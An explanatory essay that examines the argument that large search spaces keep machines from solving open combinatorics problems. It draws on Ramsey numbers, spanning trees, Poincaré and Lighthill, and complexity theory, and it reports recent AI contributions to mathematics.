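# Can AI make progress on open combinatorics problems? The search-space objection and its record

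## Open problems in combinatorics and how large their search spaces are

Combinatorics is the branch of mathematics that deals with counting and with finite structures, such as networks of points and lines, tables of symbols, and ways of colouring a set of numbers. Many of its problems can be stated with almost no background. A common first example is that any party of six people includes three who all know each other or three who are all strangers. Mathematicians study such claims using a *graph*, a set of points with lines, called edges, between some or all pairs of them. Here the graph has six points, one for each person, and an edge between every two. Colour an edge red if the two people know each other and blue if they do not. The claim is then that every such colouring contains a triangle whose edges are all the same colour.

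If every edge among six points is coloured red or blue, some three of the points form a triangle of a single colour. Five edges leave each point, so at least three of the edges at any chosen point share a colour, say red. If a red edge joins two of the points where those three edges end, it completes a red triangle with the chosen point. Otherwise, those three points form a blue triangle. Five points are not enough, because a pentagon with red sides and blue diagonals has no triangle of a single colour. *An easy upper bound for Ramsey numbers* (2016) uses this pentagon to show that six is the exact threshold, which mathematicians write as R(3,3) = 6. In general, the *Ramsey number* R(s,t) is the smallest n such that every red-blue colouring of the edges among n points contains s points with only red edges between them or t points with only blue ones.

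The threshold is unknown when groups of five replace triangles. *Small Ramsey Numbers* (Radziszowski, 1994), a survey last revised in April 2026, gives 43 ≤ R(5,5) ≤ 46. The exact value is an open problem as Dean and Naibo (2024) define it in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*: mathematicians currently have neither a proof nor a refutation. Whether a problem is open therefore depends on what people know at the time, and people can be wrong about that. Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, mentions a question of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, number 397 on the standard list, which turned out to be an exercise from the 2012 selection test for China's school olympiad team. Number 728 on the same list was open, but it was minor and was solved with known methods. By contrast, specialists have worked on R(5,5) for decades.

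### Three kinds of question

A colouring is *good* if no group of five points has all ten of its edges in one colour. The simplest goal is to find a good colouring of a particular size, as Exoo did for 42 points in 1989. Anyone can check his colouring by confirming that both colours occur in each of its 850,668 groups of five points. A *witness* is a finite object like this one, which settles a question once someone has found and checked it. Exoo's witness shows that 42 points are too few to force a one-colour group of five, so the unknown number R(5,5) has a *lower bound*, or proved minimum, of 43.

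A solution can be quick to check even when the number of candidates is enormous. *Lower bounds for Ramsey numbers* (Cremer, 2026) proves that R(6,8) ≥ 135 by giving a red-blue colouring of the lines between 134 points in which no six points are joined entirely by red lines and no eight entirely by blue. There are 2⁸⁹¹¹ ways to colour those lines, but two independently written programs each verified the colouring in less than a tenth of a second.

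Proving an *upper bound*, or maximum, usually takes a different sort of work. In *R(5,5) ≤ 46*, Angeltveit and McKay (2024) had to prove that no good colouring on 46 points exists, which meant accounting for every possible colouring. A search that finds nothing proves this only if it provably covers every case. Angeltveit and McKay (2017), in *R(5,5) ≤ 48*, report that most specialists believe the true value is 43, because extensive computer searches found no good colouring on 43 points. That is decent evidence, but the proved upper bound is still 46.

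Other statements cover every size at once. Ramsey's theorem, for example, is that the number R(k,ℓ) exists for all k and ℓ. *Formalising New Mathematics in Isabelle* (2025) describes a short proof that also gives an explicit upper bound, R(k,ℓ) < 2ᵏ⁺ˡ. Computing individual Ramsey numbers could never prove the theorem, since there are infinitely many of them.

Hadamard matrices also illustrate the gap between solving particular sizes and solving all sizes. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns. The Hadamard conjecture is that one exists for every order (number of rows) divisible by four. Liu recounts that in August 2026, three researchers working with the AI system Claude announced matrices for all twelve orders below 2,000 that still lacked a known example. The conjecture remains open because each matrix settles only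 its own order, and there are infinitely many orders above 2,000.

Logicians have a classification that partly matches these distinctions. An *existence statement* (Σ₁, read "sigma-one") has the form "some finite object passes this mechanical check". If it is true, a program that tries candidates one by one will eventually confirm it. If it is false and there are infinitely many candidates, the program will run forever. A *universal statement* (Π₁, "pi-one") has the form "every one of these infinitely many cases passes this mechanical check". A search can refute it by finding an exception but can never confirm it. The Hadamard conjecture is universal in this sense, since a finite, though hopelessly long, search would give the answer for any one order. A question about a single fixed size has finitely many candidates, so a long enough search would settle it either way.

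Ramsey's theorem in its bare form ("for every k and ℓ there is some n") is neither existential nor universal, but it becomes universal when "some n" is replaced with the explicit limit 2ᵏ⁺ˡ. Proving an existence statement can also require proving that something is impossible. In *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016) proved that the positive whole numbers cannot be split into two classes so that neither contains a Pythagorean triple (three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4, 5), and that this is already impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. Dean and Naibo classify this as an existence statement because it says there is an n such that every split of 1 to n leaves a triple in one class. The witness, 7,825, is only four digits long, and practically all of the work lies in checking it.

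### How to compute the size of a search space

The *search space* of a problem is the set of all candidate solutions, whether objects or proofs. When the candidates are objects, its size is usually easy to calculate by multiplying the numbers of options for each independent choice that determines an object. For example, m choices with two options each give 2ᵐ candidates, or about 10^(0.30103m), since 0.30103 is the base-10 logarithm of 2.

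Five points have 5 × 4 / 2 = 10 edges between them, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 colourings. Six points have 15 edges and 32,768 colourings, which a laptop can check almost instantly. Forty-three points have 43 × 42 / 2 = 903 edges and 2⁹⁰³ colourings, about 10²⁷². A 44th point would add 43 edges and multiply the total by 2⁴³, or nearly nine trillion. This rapid growth in the number of combinations as a problem gets larger is called *combinatorial explosion*.

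A second example is the cap set problem in the space (Z/3)⁸, whose points are the 3⁸ = 6,561 strings of eight digits in which each digit is 0, 1 or 2. A cap set is a collection of these points in which no three different members add up to zero in every position, where sums wrap around at 3 (so 1 + 2 counts as 0). The problem is to find the largest one. Each point is either in the collection or out of it, so there are 2⁶⁵⁶¹ possible collections. The possibilities in the Pythagorean problem are counted the same way, with a two-way choice for each number from 1 to 7,825.

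| Candidates | Two-way choices | Search space | After an easy reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-colourings of the edges among 43 points | 903 | 2⁹⁰³, about 10²⁷² | at least 10²¹⁹ |
| Subsets of the 6,561 points of (Z/3)⁸ | 6,561 | 2⁶⁵⁶¹, about 10¹⁹⁷⁵ | about 10⁷⁷⁹ |
| Two-colourings of the numbers 1 to 7,825 | 7,825 | 2⁷⁸²⁵, about 10²³⁵⁵ | about 10¹¹²⁷ |

The last column is there because these sizes depend on how the problem is set up. Two colourings of the 43-point graph that differ only in the names of the points are the same colouring. There are 43!, or about 6 × 10⁵², ways to rename the points, so dividing by that number gives a lower bound on the number of different colourings. In the cap set problem, the search can be limited to collections of exactly 512 points. Many numbers up to 7,825 belong to no Pythagorean triple within the range, so their colour makes no difference. After removing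 these and using some simple symmetries, Heule and colleagues had 3,745 two-way choices left, according to Dean and Naibo. Each reduction removes nearly all the candidates, but far too many remain to list.

*Brute-force search* lists and tests candidates one after another, making little use of what the problem is about. The main alternative is *pruning*, which rules out many candidates at once without examining them. Suppose a program is looking for a colouring of the six-point graph without a one-colour triangle, and the first three edges it colours form a red triangle. The program can immediately discard all 2¹² = 4,096 ways to colour the other twelve edges, because none of them changes the red triangle.

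### Proofs as a search space

The figures in the table count objects. One can also treat finding a proof as a search, because a proof is a finite string of symbols. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, a page of 3,000 characters allows 100³⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ different texts, nearly all of them gibberish. Unlike the space of colourings on 43 points, the space of proofs is infinite, because proofs have no maximum length.

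Dean and Naibo make this precise with the *proof discovery problem*, which is to determine whether a given statement follows from a fixed set of axioms by formal rules of inference. In principle, a program could generate every string in order of length and run each through a proof checker. It would find a proof if one exists and run forever otherwise. So "this statement has a proof" is an existence statement with the proof as its witness, even when the statement to prove covers infinitely many cases.

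A problem can therefore have two search spaces with no obvious relation between their sizes. One could establish R(3,3) ≤ 6 by testing 32,768 colourings, or by finding the argument about the three red edges, which involves no particular colouring. For 43 points and groups of five, the first method would require testing 10²⁷² colourings, and nobody knows how long the shortest argument is.

### The tools

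Three kinds of software come up constantly in work on such problems. A *SAT solver* is a program that decides whether the variables of a logical formula can take values, true or false, that make the whole formula true. To hand it the triangle problem, introduce one variable per edge, true for red and false for blue, and write two conditions for every triangle: at least one edge is red, and at least one is blue. Five points give 10 variables and 20 conditions, and the solver finds an assignment such as the pentagon. Six points give 15 variables and 40 conditions, and the solver reports that no assignment works. The Pythagorean problem has the same form. For the triple 3, 4, 5 the conditions are

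(x₃ or x₄ or x₅) and (not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅),

where x₃ is true if the number 3 belongs to the first class. One such pair for every triple up to 7,825, and the formula is complete.

A *language model* is an AI system trained to continue text. Liu describes it as a function that takes a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and returns a probability for each possible next token. Given the triangle problem on five points, a language model might produce the pentagon colouring directly, a program that searches for a valid colouring, or a written argument that one exists. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the output is right, so a person or another system has to check it.

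For proofs, the checker is often *Lean*, a formal language for definitions, statements and proofs in which a small trusted program verifies every step. If Lean accepts a proof of R(3,3) ≤ 6, the formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they intended. If they forget to require that the three corners of a triangle be different points, the theorem becomes trivially true, because one point counted three times qualifies as a triangle.

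Researchers also combine Lean with SAT solvers. *An upper bound of 60 for the Ramsey number R(3,3,3,3)* (Tatarevic, 2026) proves that colouring the edges among 60 points with four colours always produces a one-colour triangle. The previous bound was 62. Tatarevic wrote in Lean the mathematical steps that break the problem into smaller cases, and two SAT solvers then refuted every resulting formula.

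### The question

Mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued from numbers like those in the table that open problems in combinatorics are beyond machines. But in August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reported that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from problems Erdős posed. Does the size of a search space prevent a machine from solving an open problem? Does the answer change when the task is to rule an object out, or to prove something for every size, rather than to find a single witness?

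## The argument from the size of the search space

The *search-space objection* is the argument that machines cannot solve a problem because its search space is too large to examine. People usually state it in a sentence or two, but it needs three premises:

1. The candidates are astronomically many.
2. A machine can find a solution only by examining a substantial share of them.
3. People get round this by judging which candidates are worth considering, and machines lack that judgement.

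If there are too many candidates and a machine has to examine a good share of them, the machine will fail. The claim about human judgement is meant to explain why mathematicians still sometimes solve problems with enormous search spaces.

The edges among 43 points have about 10²⁷² colourings. A computer that had tested a billion billion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tested about 4 × 10³⁵. Nobody disputes that there are this many candidates, so whether the argument succeeds depends on its other two premises.

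### Poincaré and Lighthill

In *L'Invention Mathématique*, a 1908 lecture that became a chapter of *Science and Method*, Henri Poincaré argued that anyone can combine known mathematical ideas, but that most of the combinations are worthless. The usual English translation calls them "infinite in number", though Poincaré wrote *en nombre fini* (finite in number). His concern was the time needed to search them, and he compared the inventor to a buyer with more samples than he could look through in a lifetime. He then partly withdrew the comparison, because the bad samples never even come to a good mathematician's mind. He argued that mathematical work consists in choosing, and so "it could not be done by a machine, however perfect". The rules of choice are "felt rather than formulated", and he asked how anyone could imagine a sieve that applied them mechanically.

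Poincaré's explanation of how people find good combinations was partly mechanical. He suggested that the unconscious mind forms large numbers of combinations automatically, and that only the elegant ones stir a mathematician's sense of beauty and reach consciousness. But the unconscious could not form every combination either, and if it formed a few at random it would probably miss the good one. So he added that earlier conscious work selects some of the ingredients, and that every combination the unconscious forms contains at least one of these. He also admitted that selection by beauty can go wrong. Some ideas that came to him with a feeling of certainty failed when he checked them, and almost all of those would have been elegant if true.

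The same worry later affected research funding. Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an applied mathematician at Cambridge, for an outsider's view of AI, and his survey opens the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). He identified one general cause of the field's disappointments as "failure to recognise the implications of the combinatorial explosion". In the 1950s and early 1960s, researchers had hoped to prove theorems by running the systematic procedures of mathematical logic on a computer. According to Lighthill, the explosion quickly cancelled out any gain in computer power. In the colouring problem, for example, a machine a trillion times faster would not make up for the extra colourings a 44th point adds.

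Lighthill accepted that mathematicians used computers with great success to find counterexamples and to finish proofs that had only a finite number of cases left to check. He was criticising general-purpose reasoning programs, which in his view worked only with *heuristics*, meaning stored knowledge from human experience of the problem. For instance, a program looking for a route through a graph needed a person's estimate of how close each point was to the goal.

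The computer scientist John McCarthy, in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey"*, replied that AI researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, although some had briefly been too optimistic about general-purpose methods. He wrote that a heuristic, in the usual sense, is a device for reducing the explosion. That definition does not specify where the device comes from. McCarthy also thought that the right method depends more on the problem than on who or what is solving it. Both people and machines have to pick out the relevant information and break the problem into parts that can be handled separately.

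Later writers have taken up both sides. Meyer (2018), in *A Popperian Falsification of Artificial Intelligence*, defends Lighthill and argues, largely from chess, that the combinatorial explosion still limits programs but not people. Dean and Naibo don't rely on the claim about human judgement. They expect open questions to stay hard for computers for essentially the same reason they are hard for people, and they describe the machine results they examined, including the Pythagorean proof, as refined brute-force search. Their case rests on theorems about computation, so it doesn't depend on a simple count of candidates.

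### The cheapest network joining 50 points

A machine does not always have to examine a substantial share of the candidates, as a standard problem from computer science shows. Fifty towns need a cable network, and the cost of a cable between any two of them is known. The task is to find the cheapest set of cables that connects all the towns.

There are 50 × 49 / 2 = 1,225 possible edges. The cheapest network contains no loop, because removing one edge of a loop leaves everything connected and saves money. A connected network without loops is a *tree*, and a tree that reaches every point is a *spanning tree*. A spanning tree on 50 points has 49 edges. By Cayley's formula, n points have nⁿ⁻² spanning trees, so 50 points have 50⁴⁸, or about 3.6 × 10⁸¹.

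Kruskal's algorithm, which dates from 1956, finds the cheapest one as follows:

1. Sort the 1,225 edges from cheapest to most expensive.
2. Go down the list and take each edge, unless it would close a loop with edges already taken. In that case, discard it for good.
3. Stop after taking 49 edges.

Computer scientists call this method *greedy* because each step takes the best option available and no later step reverses it. Sorting the list takes fewer than 11,500 comparisons between two costs, so a laptop finishes almost instantly.

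A greedy method gives the best tree, the one with the least total weight, though this isn't obvious. The proof assumes that no two edges have the same weight (numbering the edges takes care of ties). For any division of the points into two groups, the best tree must contain the lightest edge e between the groups. If it didn't, adding e would create a loop, which would have to cross back between the groups along some other edge f. Replacing f with e would keep all the points connected and reduce the total weight, so the original tree could not have been the best.

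Just before the algorithm takes any edge, say from u to v, the points can be divided into two groups. One contains u and every point connected to it by the edges already taken, and the other contains the remaining points, including v. No edge earlier on the list runs between these groups. If one did, its ends would have been unconnected when the algorithm reached it, so the algorithm would have taken it, and both ends would now be in the same group. The edge from u to v is therefore the cheapest between the groups and belongs to the cheapest tree. This is true of all 49 edges the algorithm takes, so together they form that tree.

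The algorithm never compares two complete trees. Each tree uses 49 of the 1,225 edges, so by symmetry each edge belongs to 4% of the trees. Choosing the first edge eliminates the 96% of trees that don't contain it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*, describes a similar case, the problem of pairing n men with n women so that everyone gets a willing partner. Brute force would require checking n! pairings, about 3 × 10⁶⁴ when n is 50. A method taught in every introductory algorithms course takes a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n.

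The size of a search space does limit how quickly the best answer can be found, but much less than the objection requires. *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Zadeh, 2026) explains that a comparison between two costs has two possible outcomes, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ answers. Any of the 50⁴⁸ trees could be the cheapest, so at least 271 comparisons are necessary in the worst case. The true minimum can be higher. Six points have 1,296 spanning trees, and counting them gives a minimum of 11 comparisons, but Zadeh proves that some sets of costs require at least 16. Zadeh also gives a method that always needs fewer than 5.824 comparisons per edge, or about 7,100 for the fifty towns. It adapts part of *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026), which settled the decades-old question of whether a method that only compares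 costs and makes no random choices can find the cheapest tree in time proportional to the number of edges.

A problem with a smaller search space can be much harder. Suppose no town may have more than two cables, so the network has to be a single path through all fifty. There are 50!/2 such paths, about 1.5 × 10⁶⁴. Each is also a spanning tree, so the new rule leaves only about one in 10¹⁷ of the original candidates. But finding the cheapest path is a version of the *travelling salesman problem*, and no known method solves it quickly for every set of costs. The proof above no longer works, because adding e may give some town a third cable.

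The greedy method can fail with only four towns. Suppose the cables cost 1 for BC, 2 for AB, 3 for BD, 4 for AC, and 100 each for AD and CD. The greedy method takes BC and AB. Since B then has its two cables, the method can reach D only with a cable that costs 100. The total is 103, while the path D–B–C–A costs 8.

*AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, points out that current software can often solve practical instances of the travelling salesman problem, or at least get close to the best answer, even though the problem is hard in the worst case.

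### Guessing a random key

The objection does hold for some problems, such as guessing a secret key made of 128 random binary digits. There are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, far fewer than the number of spanning trees on 50 points. At a billion billion guesses a second, trying every key would take about 11 trillion years.

The only way to test a key is to enter all of it and see whether it works. A key with 127 correct digits fails in the same way as one with 64 correct. After k different guesses, the chance of having found the right key is k/2¹²⁸, whatever order the guesses were made in. For a real cipher this is partly an assumption, because cryptographers know of no useful shortcut for a well-designed one but haven't proved that none exists.

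Suppose the lock also showed whether the first 64 digits were right. Finding the two halves separately would take at most 2⁶⁵ guesses, or less than 40 seconds at the same speed. If the lock instead showed how many digits were right before the first mistake, 128 guesses would be enough to work out the key. The search space is the same size in all three versions.

People are no better than machines at guessing random keys, which is a problem for the objection as a whole. Both have to try a large share of the keys, because nothing distinguishes the right one in advance. In problems where human judgement does help, the candidates must differ in some way that people can detect without trying them all. Showing that a machine cannot detect that difference requires a further argument.

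### What partial candidates reveal

The difficulty of a search depends on whether partial candidates give information about complete ones. A partial candidate is one with only some of its choices made, such as three edges of a tree or the first 64 digits of a key. In the network problem, one can prove that an edge belongs to the best tree before choosing any of the others, but with the key, one cannot tell whether the first 64 digits are right until the rest are right too.

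Many open problems in combinatorics seem to lie between these extremes. In the search for a good colouring on 43 points, pruning works, but it can't start until at least ten edges have colours. A program can also use complete colourings, by counting the groups of five points whose edges all have one colour. A random colouring has about 1,880 of these on average, out of 962,598 groups. Recolouring one edge affects only the 10,660 groups that contain it, so a program can change one edge at a time and keep the changes that lower the count. It's much less clear whether a colouring with three one-colour groups is anywhere near one with none, and there may well be no good colouring on 43 points.

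### What a mechanical sieve would have to do

Poincaré thought that no machine could choose well because nobody could state the rules of choice. In 1908 that was a reasonable inference, since a machine could follow only the rules that its designers had worked out. A *learned preference* is a function that scores candidates, or possible next steps, and that a training program adjusts to fit a large number of examples. Nobody has to write the rule down, and often nobody can extract it afterwards. According to the post on Computational Complexity, people can, for the most part, study neural networks only through their inputs and outputs. A language model's probabilities for the next token are a learned preference in this sense. Mathematicians cannot put their taste into words, but that doesn't show that a machine couldn't acquire something similar.

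The resulting preference might not be good enough. To do the job of Poincaré's sieve, which avoided forming useless combinations, it would have to act before a candidate is complete and be very accurate. Suppose a program colours the 861 edges among 42 points one at a time, aiming for a good colouring such as Exoo's, and each choice has a 90% chance of keeping a good colouring possible. The program would need about 10³⁹ attempts, on average, to complete one. At 99% it would need about 5,700. Real choices are neither independent nor equally difficult, so these numbers are only a rough guide, but a modest gain in judgement can clearly be worth more than any realistic gain in speed.

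The preference could still be wrong most of the time, as long as a reliable check followed, which Poincaré also needed. For a problem like this, 5,700 checks at a tenth of a second each would take less than ten minutes.

A preference is harder to carry over to a problem that nobody has solved. People can supply examples of success only from solved problems, and if the answer to an open problem looked much like those, a specialist might already have found it. A program that merely imitated mathematicians' taste could pass over the same candidates they did. It might still succeed by applying that taste to many more candidates than a person has time for. It could also learn from its own attempts, using the check to tell which ones worked.

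Lighthill's point about borrowed knowledge also applies here. If people had to supply a new heuristic for every problem, the machine would only be carrying out their ideas. By late 2026 they generally no longer had to. Rybin (2026), in *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, tested an OpenAI model on several classes of open problem. For mixed-integer programming, which includes the travelling salesman problem, Rybin picked ten problems that nine years of work on commercial solvers and human-designed algorithms had failed to settle. The prompt told the model to design specialised algorithms but didn't supply any. A single agent, running for half an hour on average, produced its own mixture of heuristics, tree searches and proofs, and it outperformed all human-designed software at finding and proving the best solutions. The agent had learned from human writing, as every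 mathematician has. It could also search the internet, and the literature already contained the answer to a small number of the problems.

The spanning-tree problem is another example. In *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) gave an algorithm that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of edges. Finding such an algorithm had been an open problem for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes their statement that AI generated the main ideas.

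## The argument from complexity theory

A problem with 10⁸¹ candidates can be easy and one with 10⁶⁴ can be hard, so anyone who argues that machines will fail needs a better measure of difficulty than the number of candidates. Dean and Naibo take theirs from *computational complexity theory*, the study of how many steps a problem requires from any method that solves it. Their paper circulated in 2024, and the journal Philosophia Mathematica published a revised version, *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty* (2025), the following year. The argument has four steps:

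1. Finding proofs is a central goal of mathematics.
2. The difficulty of finding proofs is the difficulty of deciding, for an arbitrary statement, whether the axioms prove it.
3. That decision problem has very high computational complexity.
4. No hardware that people can build and use will solve problems of such high complexity in general.

Dean and Naibo conclude that AI will not make it much easier to settle open questions. They expect computers to become more important for calculating, checking proofs and suggesting conjectures, since none of these tasks requires an unbounded search. In *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty (summary)*, a post for the newsletter Silicon Reckoner, they weaken step 2, saying that the complexity of the decision problem only approximates the difficulty of finding proofs.

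### No program can decide what is provable

In the 1920s, David Hilbert and his collaborators hoped for a mechanical procedure that would determine whether any given statement has a proof. The mathematician G. H. Hardy doubted that there was one. If there were, he wrote in 1929, "our activities as mathematicians would come to an end". Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists. One way to see why is as follows:

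1. Suppose a program D could take any statement and correctly report whether the axioms prove it.
2. Take any program A. If A eventually stops, the axioms prove the statement "A stops", because a list of every step in the run amounts to a proof. If A runs forever, the axioms don't prove it, assuming they prove only true statements of this kind.
3. D could therefore determine whether any given program stops.
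4. Now write a program Z that runs D on the statement "Z stops" and then does the opposite. (A standard trick lets a program refer to its own text.) Z runs forever if D reports yes and stops if D reports no. D is wrong about Z either way, so D cannot exist.

A program that lists every possible proof therefore has no way to calculate when it can safely give up. If the length of a statement gave a computable limit on the length of its shortest proof, a program could check every string up to that limit and report that no proof exists if it found none, and that program would be D. So for any computable limit, even 2^(2ⁿ) symbols for a statement with n symbols, some provable statement has only longer proofs.

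### Arithmetic with addition only

Some parts of mathematics are simple enough to have a decision procedure. *Presburger arithmetic* consists of statements about whole numbers that use addition but not multiplication, such as "every x equals y + y or y + y + 1 for some y". In 1930, Mojżesz Presburger published a procedure for deciding whether such statements are true. Programmers who tried it on early computers found it impractical even for very simple statements.

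Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that every procedure for deciding statements of Presburger arithmetic takes more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps on at least one statement of each sufficiently large length n. Here c is a positive constant that depends on the notation but not on the procedure. If c were 0.1, the bound would be about 4 billion steps for 50 symbols, 2 × 10¹⁹ for 60 and 10³⁰⁸ for 100, because every ten extra symbols would square it.

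Better judgement would not help with these statements, because the bound holds even for *nondeterministic* machines, which are imaginary machines that make the right guess whenever there is one. Fischer and Rabin also showed that, for any set of axioms a program can quickly recognise, the shortest proofs of some true statements are doubly exponential in length. Nobody could write such a proof down, even with a perfect version of Poincaré's sieve.

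### Gödel's letter and satisfiability

Open problems that anyone hopes to solve presumably have proofs of manageable length. In a March 1956 letter to John von Neumann, the logician Kurt Gödel asked how many steps the best possible machine would need to determine whether a statement has a proof of length n. As 新智元's *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), a Chinese news article, recounts, Gödel saw that if the answer were about n or n², machines could take over all of mathematicians' mental work on yes-or-no questions. Mathematicians could choose n so large that, if the machine found no proof, there would be no point in thinking further about the problem.

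There are 10⁶⁰⁰⁰ possible texts of 3,000 characters, but a method whose number of steps was the square of the text's length would need only 9 million steps. Gödel thought such a large reduction was quite possible, because some other finite problems allow one. He also asked how much one can generally improve on trying every candidate in a combinatorial problem. He was therefore already distinguishing the size of a search space from the number of steps needed to search it.

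Gödel's question is now part of the *P versus NP* problem. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that some method solves in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class in which every "yes" answer has a witness that a program can check that quickly. Satisfiability, which SAT solvers work on, is in NP because a program can substitute the proposed values into the formula and check the result. Deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is also in NP, with the proof as the witness.

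In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that satisfiability is *NP-complete*: any instance of a problem in NP can be efficiently translated into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the answer is yes. A fast method for satisfiability would therefore give a fast method for Gödel's problem, though its running time might grow as a much higher power of n than n². Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, which would mean that no such method exists. Nobody had published a proof by late November 2026, when Aaronson gave P ≠ NP a probability of 96%.

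Dean and Naibo wrote that every known method for satisfiability took exponential time in the worst case. In October 2026, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) presented a faster method, discovered by a Claude model, for formulas with at most three terms in each condition. It takes 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ steps for n variables, so the exponent grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n. This refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption in complexity theory that no such method exists. The method isn't fast enough to show that P = NP. The undecidability of provability and the Fischer–Rabin bound don't depend on the hypothesis.

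Parallel hardware does not remove these limits either. As Dean and Naibo point out, a chip has a fixed number of processors, so it can cut the running time only by a fixed factor. If each extra variable doubles the work, a million processors can handle only about twenty more variables in the same time.

### Rabin's conclusion

In "Theoretical Impediments to Artificial Intelligence", a 1974 lecture in Stockholm, Rabin suggested that the poor performance of theorem-proving programs might be inherent. He thought it would "very often, perhaps even almost always" be impossible in practice to find a proof of a rather short statement or to settle whether one exists.

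The theorem Rabin proved with Fischer only guarantees at least one hard statement of each large length. The number of statements grows exponentially with length, so the hard ones could be rare. Rabin also limited his conclusion to general-purpose provers, meaning programs that have to handle every statement in some formal language. According to Dean and Naibo, he already recognised that it matters which statements people ask about.

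### Two claims about earlier machine results

By 2024, machines had nevertheless settled several open questions. Dean and Naibo discuss three results: a computer proof of the Robbins conjecture in algebra, the Pythagorean proof, and FunSearch, a system in which a language model wrote programs that construct cap sets. They claim that all three were refined forms of brute-force search and that each settled only an existence statement. If so, these successes are unsurprising, because a long enough search confirms any true existence statement. Most famous open questions are universal or more complicated in form. Mathematicians have usually settled longstanding questions by developing new concepts or borrowing methods from apparently unrelated fields.

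When Dean and Naibo call a search brute force, they also mean that general settings, rather than facts about the problem, determine the order in which it tries candidates, and that it has too many steps for a person to follow. A search can meet this description and still skip nearly all the candidates. Dean and Naibo acknowledge that the Pythagorean and cap set searches covered only a small fraction of the possibilities, and they ask whether this was due to the methods, the problems, or luck. Whatever the explanation, these results count against the premise that a machine must examine a substantial share of the search space.

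It is also hard to say which recent systems are "general" in this sense. The OpenAI model in Rybin's test had general training but wrote a specialised algorithm for each problem, much as a mathematician with a broad education does.

The undecidability theorem is a problem for the claim about existence statements, because it shows that a question can have this simple form and still be extremely hard. "This program stops" and "this statement has a proof" are both existence statements, and no program can decide all statements of either kind. Brute force will eventually confirm the true ones, but the time it takes can exceed any limit calculated beforehand.

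The logical form of a question can also change as people learn more about it. Turing expressed the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as a statement of the form "for every n there is an m". Georg Kreisel later found an equivalent universal statement. Dean and Naibo note that once someone proves a statement, it becomes provably equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. They treat logical form only as a first indication of difficulty, which seems reasonable given how long some universal questions have stayed open.

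In their summary, Dean and Naibo concede that nothing in principle rules out a machine proving a famous conjecture essentially by brute force, since a search through proofs could succeed even when the statement is universal. They knew of no significant universal question that automated methods had settled. Aaronson (2026) has since reported, in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, that Levent Alpöge used Anthropic models to obtain a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis in November 2026.

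### The worst case and the particular problem

The theorems behind steps 3 and 4 concern *worst-case difficulty*, the time a method needs on the hardest inputs of a given size. They don't assign a difficulty to a single question, such as whether R(5,5) equals 43. If one program prints "yes" and another prints "no", one of them answers that question correctly and instantly. Nobody knows which one, but the theorems don't measure that ignorance. The Fischer–Rabin bound applies only to sufficiently long statements for a similar reason, since a procedure could store the answers to all shorter ones in a table.

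A hard class of problems can also contain a large easy part. Suppose every condition in a formula has only two terms, as in "a or b". A program can then decide whether the formula is satisfiable as follows:

1. Pick a variable and make it true. Any condition that now has one false term forces its other term to be true, which may force further terms in turn.
2. If this chain ends without a contradiction, keep all these values. Every condition that contains one of these variables now holds, and the others are unaffected. They are simply some of the original conditions, so the program never has to revise these values.
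3. If there is a contradiction, make the variable false instead and follow the chain again. If that also fails, the formula is unsatisfiable.
4. Repeat with the remaining variables.

With n variables, this takes at most 2n chains, even though there are 2ⁿ possible assignments. The method fails for three terms, as in the triangle problem, because making one term false leaves a choice between the other two, and the program may later have to undo that choice. But some formulas of this kind are easy for other reasons, and SAT solvers do well on large classes of them.

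The 2026 work on satisfiability is an extreme example of how little a worst-case theorem can mean for real problems. OpenAI also announced a method that refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that even the better of the two versions in OpenAI's paper tries every assignment unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses (conditions). No computer could store such a formula. The theorem changed what computer scientists know about how running time grows as inputs get arbitrarily large, but the algorithm saves no time on any problem that people can write down. A lower bound that applies only at enormous sizes would be just as irrelevant to those problems.

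Dean and Naibo ask whether "naturally occurring open questions", the ones mathematicians choose to study, might be easier or harder than arbitrary statements. Answering this would require a theory that gives more weight to statements people are likely to formulate or find important, and they know of no general attempt to build one. They accept that their argument would be less relevant if the problems people care about turned out to be much easier than the worst case. They would also regard a machine solution to a longstanding open question as highly relevant evidence.

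It isn't obvious whether open problems should be easier or harder to solve than the average mathematical question. Mathematicians tend to ask about things they have some hope of understanding, which should favour statements with proofs that people can find. *Hard Proofs and Good Reasons* (2024) raises the possibility that whole fertile fields of mathematics, based on new axioms, are essentially impossible to reach from present systems. But people have failed to solve the problems that are still open, so these should be harder than average for people. They need not be as hard for a machine that makes different mistakes or can try many more approaches.

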